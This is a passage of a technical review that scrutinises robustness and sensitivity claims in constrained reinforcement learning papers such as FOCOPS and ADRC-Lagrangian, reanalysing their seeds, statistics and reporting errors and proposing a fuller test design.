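They use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. A change in λ_b therefore changes the penalty proportionally, even when all the attempts have the same task reward. But if every attempt in a group overspends, the learned penalty is the same for all of them, and subtracting the mean cancels it. Dual's fixed penalty can still favor the attempts that overspend less.

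This may explain why the combination worked better than its parts. Across eight combinations of model, environment and budget type, Dual's rate of success within budget averaged 2.9 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The average gap was 7.5 points for Rate and 14 points for a penalty based only on the amount overspent. It was 3.3 points for a simple rule with no multiplier, which gives zero reward to any attempt over budget. Most of these results come from one seed per method, and in a separate check, three seeds of the amount-only penalty differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets. The difference between Dual and the simple rule is therefore too small to show that learning the penalty helped.

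## Do the robustness claims hold across seeds and tasks?

Most of the robustness claims in this literature rest on a few runs per setting, and several rest on one task. To show that a setting hardly matters, researchers have to rule out a large difference, which a few noisy runs can't do even if their averages look alike. This is harder than showing that a new method beats an old one, which only requires a difference larger than the noise.

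Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) make one of the broadest robustness claims in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. Their method, FOCOPS, uses a formula to find the best small change to the action probabilities, trains the network to match it, and adjusts the multiplier with an ordinary dual update. They varied the cap on the multiplier and a temperature that makes the policy greedier when lowered. On average, the return was 0.3 percent lower with no cap than with the best cap, and 7.4 percent lower at other temperatures than at the best one.

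The table sets this claim beside the earlier ones.

| Study and setting varied | Range | Tasks | Seeds per setting | Spread reported | Baseline tuned equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues: dual step size, with and without a proportional term | 0.0001 to 0.1 | 4 | 4 | Averages | Yes, same step sizes |
| Belouadah and colleagues: starting value and dual step size | 4 values each | Selected navigation and locomotion tasks | Not stated | Learning curves only | Same values, but only CSPO had α set by task family |
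| Chen and colleagues: base policy learning rate | 0.2 to 4 times the default | 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes, same factors |
| Mingxu Zhang and colleagues: path speed c_r, gains k_ap and k_ad | 5-fold for c_r, 100-fold for the gains | 2 | Probably 1 | No | No, library defaults |
| Yu and colleagues: β | 0.1 to 5 | 1 | Probably 5 | Yes | No baseline in the sweep |
| Zhang and colleagues: FOCOPS cap | 1 to unlimited | 6 | Not stated | No | Yes, same caps |
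| Zhang and colleagues: FOCOPS temperature | 0.1 to 5 | 6 | Not stated | No | No counterpart |

Only Stooke et al. varied two settings together. Chen et al. and Yu et al. report the spread of their results, but only for one task each. FOCOPS covers six tasks but doesn't report a spread.

Chen and colleagues report their results in enough detail to check. At the lowest learning rate, their InvLin rule leads the constant rate by 81 points, or 3.7 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. At most of the other rates, the two are too close to tell apart. The claim therefore holds on one task, for learning rates that are too low.

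### What the FOCOPS averages leave out

The six FOCOPS tasks limit simulated robots to half the speed an unconstrained PPO agent reaches. Zhang and colleagues report each return and cost as a fraction of that agent's, so the cost should be about 0.5.

The 7.4 percent loss is an average over nine temperatures, most of which were reasonable choices. At temperatures between 1 and 3, the average return stayed between 0.70 and 0.73. At 0.1 it fell to 0.53, a loss of 27 percent, and the walker's return fell by half. The average cost stayed at 0.50 or 0.51 at every temperature, so the temperature affected how well the robots walked but not whether they kept to the limit.

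The 0.3 percent figure for the cap compares only two values, 2 and unlimited. The rounded results in the appendix suggest a loss nearer 1 percent, which is still small. More seriously, a cap of 1 gave the highest average return, 0.74, but costs rose to 0.61 on the half-cheetah and 0.62 on the swimmer because the penalty could not grow large enough. This cap would rank best on a sensitivity measure based on return alone.

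In the same sweep, FOCOPS had a clear advantage over PPO-Lagrangian, whose average return fell from 0.66 with a cap of 1 to 0.55 without one. FOCOPS is fairly robust to its cap and temperature. But every run used a dual step size of 0.01 and a starting value of zero, so its robustness to these two settings, which cause most trouble elsewhere, is untested.

Averaging the losses at arbitrary values makes the result depend on which values the researchers included. Another way to measure sensitivity is to ask how much a user would gain by tuning the setting separately for every task:

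S = (average over tasks of the best return on each task) − (best average return from one shared value)

For the FOCOPS temperature, the first term is 0.767 and the second is 0.732, so S is 0.035, or about 5 percent of the return. This is probably too high, since the best of ten noisy results is partly luck. For PPO-Lagrangian's cap, S is only 0.020, although removing the cap lowers the return by 17 percent. S measures the loss for a user who has found a good shared value, but doesn't measure the loss from a bad guess. A sensitivity study should report both.

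### Two comparisons with five seeds

The main results of *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* include a spread over five seeds, so readers can estimate how certain each difference is. On CarPush with PPO, the ordinary dual update exceeded the limit in 68.5 ± 19.0 percent of training episodes and ADRC-Lagrangian in 42.2 ± 15.3 percent. If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, which the paper does not specify, the standard error of the difference is:

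√((19.0² + 15.3²) / 5) = 10.9

The difference of 26.2 points is 2.4 standard errors. With so few runs, the 95 percent interval for the true difference is about 1 to 52 points. ADRC-Lagrangian probably reduces violations here, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

The violations did not clearly differ in size, however. The average excess was 12.4 ± 3.1 with a PID update and 11.7 ± 8.0 with ADRC-Lagrangian. The difference of 0.7 is a fifth of a standard error, and its interval runs from about −9 to 10, so the two methods may be equally good on this measure, or either may be much better.

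More seeds would narrow these intervals, but slowly. With spreads like those in the first comparison, each method would need about 47 runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With five runs per method, the true difference would have to be at least 30 points to give the same chance.

Consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than any of these single comparisons. With PPO, ADRC-Lagrangian had the lowest violation rate on all 12 combinations of robot and task. If the three methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about 1 in 530,000. With TRPO, it had the lowest rate on 11 combinations and tied on the other.

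The advantage was less consistent with the two off-policy algorithms. ADRC-Lagrangian was lowest on eight of 12 combinations with TD3 and on six with DDPG, compared with about four expected by chance. The claim that it improves any Lagrangian method is therefore well supported for PPO and TRPO and weakly supported for DDPG. All of these comparisons use the library's default gains for PID, so they don't show that ADRC-Lagrangian beats a tuned PID update.

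### How many runs lie behind a figure

The ADRC paper gives two very different violation rates for the TRPO baseline with the ordinary dual update on RacecarGoal: 64.3 ± 23.4 percent in the main results and 87.3 percent in the sensitivity results. The first rate comes from five seeds. The paper gives no seed count for the sensitivity results, but judging by the numbers, each appears to be a single run.

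A single run of 4 million steps has 4,000 episodes, so its violation rate must be a multiple of 0.025 percent. Every violation rate in the sensitivity and ablation results on the navigation tasks is such a multiple, after rounding. These figures therefore probably come from single runs. An average over five runs could be any multiple of 0.005 percent and would fit the pattern only about 40 percent of the time, so more than 40 different averages would almost never all fit by chance. The main figure of 64.31 does not fit.

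If so, the two baseline figures are compatible, since 87.3 is one standard deviation above the five-seed average. But the sensitivity results would then be far noisier than the main ones. On CarPush with PPO, the five values of c_r gave rates of 45, 16, 57, 12 and 34 percent. Their standard deviation is 19 points, only slightly more than the 15 points across seeds at the default setting. On RacecarGoal, the standard deviation across c_r was 13 points, less than the 22 points across seeds.

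Changing k_ap had the largest effects. On RacecarGoal it moved the rate by 50 points, but if seeds cause a roughly normal spread of 22 points, three runs of the same setting would differ by that much nearly a quarter of the time. On CarPush it moved the rate by 70 points, from 16 to 86 percent. Seeds with a spread of 15 points would very rarely produce such a gap, so the method is probably sensitive to k_ap on that task, although that spread is estimated from five runs. The sweeps don't show whether the method is robust or sensitive to c_r and k_ad.

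The method also looked better in single runs than over five seeds. In the single-run PPO sweeps, its default setting had a violation rate 46 points below PID's on RacecarGoal and 51 points below on CarPush. In the main results, which use five seeds, the differences were 25 and 20 points.

Some of the ADRC paper's numbers appear under more than one label:

- The main text's CarPush results for DDPG, TD3 and TRPO appear in the appendix as CarGoal results, with the ordinary and PID updates swapped for DDPG and TD3.
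- In the appendix's k_ap results, the PPO figures on RacecarGoal for 0.1 and 0.01 are copies of the TRPO figures.
- The ablation's two labels, for removing the moving path and for fixing the observer gain, change places between tables, so it isn't clear which part of the method matters more.

The PPO results on CarPush used above are the same in both places.

CSPO's violation counts don't seem to match the number of seeds reported. Belouadah and colleagues used five seeds and report the average number of violations across them. Five whole numbers can only average to a multiple of 0.2, but CSPO's figure on the hopper is 13.33 ± 5.77. Three runs with 10, 10 and 20 violations would give these values. On the half-cheetah the average is 40.25, which suggests four runs. The averages may leave out runs without violations, since those have no recovery time to measure. In that case CSPO was safer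 than the figures suggest, but if the missing runs failed for another reason, it was less safe.

### Why an average can mislead

Even when the average cost equals the limit, about half of the runs can exceed it. The average also depends heavily on a few very bad episodes.

On the hopper task in the ADRC paper, where the cost limit was 25, the final policy had an average cost of 48.2 when PPO was trained with a PID update and 8.2 with ADRC-Lagrangian. Yet the two policies exceeded the limit in similar shares of episodes, 30 and 25 percent. The PID policy's violations must have been severe, with an average cost above 100 in those episodes, while ADRC-Lagrangian's must have been mild. The ADRC-Lagrangian policy is much better for limiting total cost, but neither policy is suitable if every episode must stay within the limit.

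Returns can also split into groups. On the hopper, Yu and colleagues report a return of 962 ± 753 for PPO-Lagrangian. Three runs at 1,512 and two at 137 would produce these numbers, with no run near the average. Episodes end when the hopper falls, so it is plausible that some runs learn to hop and others keep falling. The average would then mostly measure how many runs succeeded.

Belouadah and colleagues report interquartile means, which drop the top and bottom quarter of the results. This makes the averages more stable, but it can hide outliers, which are often what matters in safety work. With five seeds, a single disastrous run is dropped completely, so a method that fails on one seed in five can score as well as one that never fails.

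OmniSafe's *Case Study* also removes outliers. It compares algorithms over five seeds by the distribution of their episode costs, after dropping data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. This removes about 0.3 percent of the data if costs are normally distributed, but often they aren't. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and 95 percent of episodes have a cost of 20 while the rest have a cost of 300. The mean is 34 and the standard deviation is 61, so the cutoff is 217. The filter removes every episode with a cost of 300, and the mean falls to 20, which is below the limit.

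This filter removes extreme costs, which is an odd choice for a study that measures oscillation partly by the largest violation. OmniSafe still found large oscillations with PPO-Lagrangian and smaller ones with a PID update. The finding of large oscillations probably holds, since the filter should make oscillations look smaller. The comparison between methods is less certain, because the filter may have removed more extreme costs from one method than from another.

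### The same methods in different studies

Several recent papers reran the same baselines, which gives a partial replication. With a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's results agree well on some tasks. On Goal with the Point robot, Belouadah and colleagues found a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, and Spoor and colleagues found 22.8 at 25.5. These results are close even though Spoor and colleagues started λ a thousand times higher and trained for 3.5 times as long. On the ant, three papers found returns of 3,134, 3,206 and 3,387.

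On the hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 607 in Belouadah and colleagues' runs, 962 in Yu and colleagues' comparison and 1,683 in Spoor and colleagues' runs. These differences are as large as many of the improvements that papers report for new methods. Longer training may explain the highest figure, and chance probably contributed to all three. A new method that returned 1,600 on the hopper would score more than twice as high as the first baseline but slightly lower than the last.

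Results for the PID update vary even more between studies, even on a task where PPO-Lagrangian was stable. On Goal with the Point robot, Belouadah and colleagues' PID update returned 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, while Spoor and colleagues' PI update returned 24.7 at a cost of 30.8. Part of the gap comes from the difference in cost, but the ordinary update returned over 20 in both studies. Spoor and colleagues used very small gains, and Belouadah and colleagues don't list theirs. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, Belouadah and colleagues' PID update did much better than the ordinary one. The improvement that Stooke and colleagues measured with well-chosen gains therefore doesn't automatically carry over to other gains and tasks.

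The ranking of FOCOPS also changed. In the original paper, it had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on all six speed-limit tasks, and its return on the humanoid was almost ten times as high (4,530 versus 471). When Belouadah and colleagues reran both on the humanoid velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return (6,415 versus 5,296). FOCOPS also had a lower return on Goal with the Point robot, where it exceeded the limit by 5.8, but it had a higher return on the half-cheetah.

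This was not an exact replication, because the original cost is the robot's speed, while the later tasks use a separate cost for breaking a velocity limit, and Belouadah and colleagues started the multiplier at 1 instead of 0. But a robustness claim should hold under changes like these. The original PPO-Lagrangian baseline also looks weak on the humanoid, since the TRPO version in the same paper scored 4,062.

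### What a convincing test would contain

A robustness test should vary the important settings together, because they interact. In the toy problem, cost oscillates when the multiplier's speed b exceeds the policy's speed a. Suppose the defaults are a = 1 and b = 0.5. Doubling b or halving a alone causes no oscillation, but doing both makes b twice as large as a, so the cost oscillates. Sweeping each speed separately over these values would make the method look robust. A joint sweep could draw random combinations of the starting value, the dual step size, the policy step size and the reward scale, along with any setting that the new method adds.

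Each method also needs the same number of training runs for tuning. The sweeps on CarPush with PPO covered nine settings of ADRC-Lagrangian, four of the PID update and one of the ordinary update. If nine settings are equally good and seeds cause a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of nine single runs will have a violation rate about 23 points below the true average, while a baseline with only one run doesn't benefit from this selection effect.

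The final comparison should use seeds that played no part in the tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on unseen seeds, following a 2018 talk by Pineau on reproducible reinforcement learning, but only with policies that had already finished training. For each algorithm, they chose the run with the highest return among those that ended within the cost limit, then tested its policy in ten new episodes. On the half-cheetah, the chosen FOCOPS policy returned 2,184, while the average over ten training runs was 1,612. On the humanoid, the chosen policy's cost was 21.6 ± 0.7, above the limit of 20.1. These tests measure how well the best policy handles new starting situations. A user who plans to train once needs to know how a typical training run turns out, which requires training on new seeds.

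Testing on held-out tasks would show whether the defaults work beyond the tasks used to choose them. Belouadah and colleagues chose one α for navigation and another for locomotion, using the same nine tasks on which they report results. They could instead choose these values on the Point robot and the ant, then test both values unchanged on the Car robot and the humanoid.

The test should also include several cost limits for every task, since the best update rule changed with the limit in Spoor and colleagues' study. FOCOPS is one of the few methods with results at three limits (25, 50 and 75 percent of the unconstrained cost). The learning curves show that it adapted to each, but the temperature and cap sweeps used only one limit, so it is unknown whether the best temperature and cap change with the limit.

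The main safety result should be the share of training runs whose final policy meets the required limit, reported with the average return and the size of the violations. Training may use a stricter limit than the required one, but choosing that limit should count toward the tuning budget.

Reliably estimating the share of runs in which a method meets the cost limit takes many runs. If all five runs meet the limit, the true share could still be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten successes out of ten raise this lower bound to 74 percent, and it takes 29 out of 29 to reach 90 percent.

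Violations during training need to be measured separately from the final policy's cost, because a method can do well on one and poorly on the other. In the ADRC paper's half-cheetah comparison, which used three seeds, an older primal-dual method called PDO exceeded the limit in 32 percent of training episodes, compared with 1 percent for the TRPO version of ADRC-Lagrangian. But PDO's final policies had a lower average cost (5.8 versus 14.6) and a slightly higher return, though both differences are within the noise. Training violations matter if the robot learns in the real world, but may not matter if it learns in a simulator.

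Such a test is feasible. Each method could be tested with 16 random combinations of settings on four tasks, with two limits and three seeds, for 384 runs. The best combination would then be run with 30 new seeds on four held-out tasks at two limits, for another 240 runs. Measuring sensitivity on the held-out tasks would take 384 more runs, with all 16 combinations and three seeds. Two methods would need 2,016 runs. Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 core-hours for 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. At 10 million steps per run, the length Belouadah and colleagues used, the comparison would take roughly 13,000 core-hours, less than a quarter as much.
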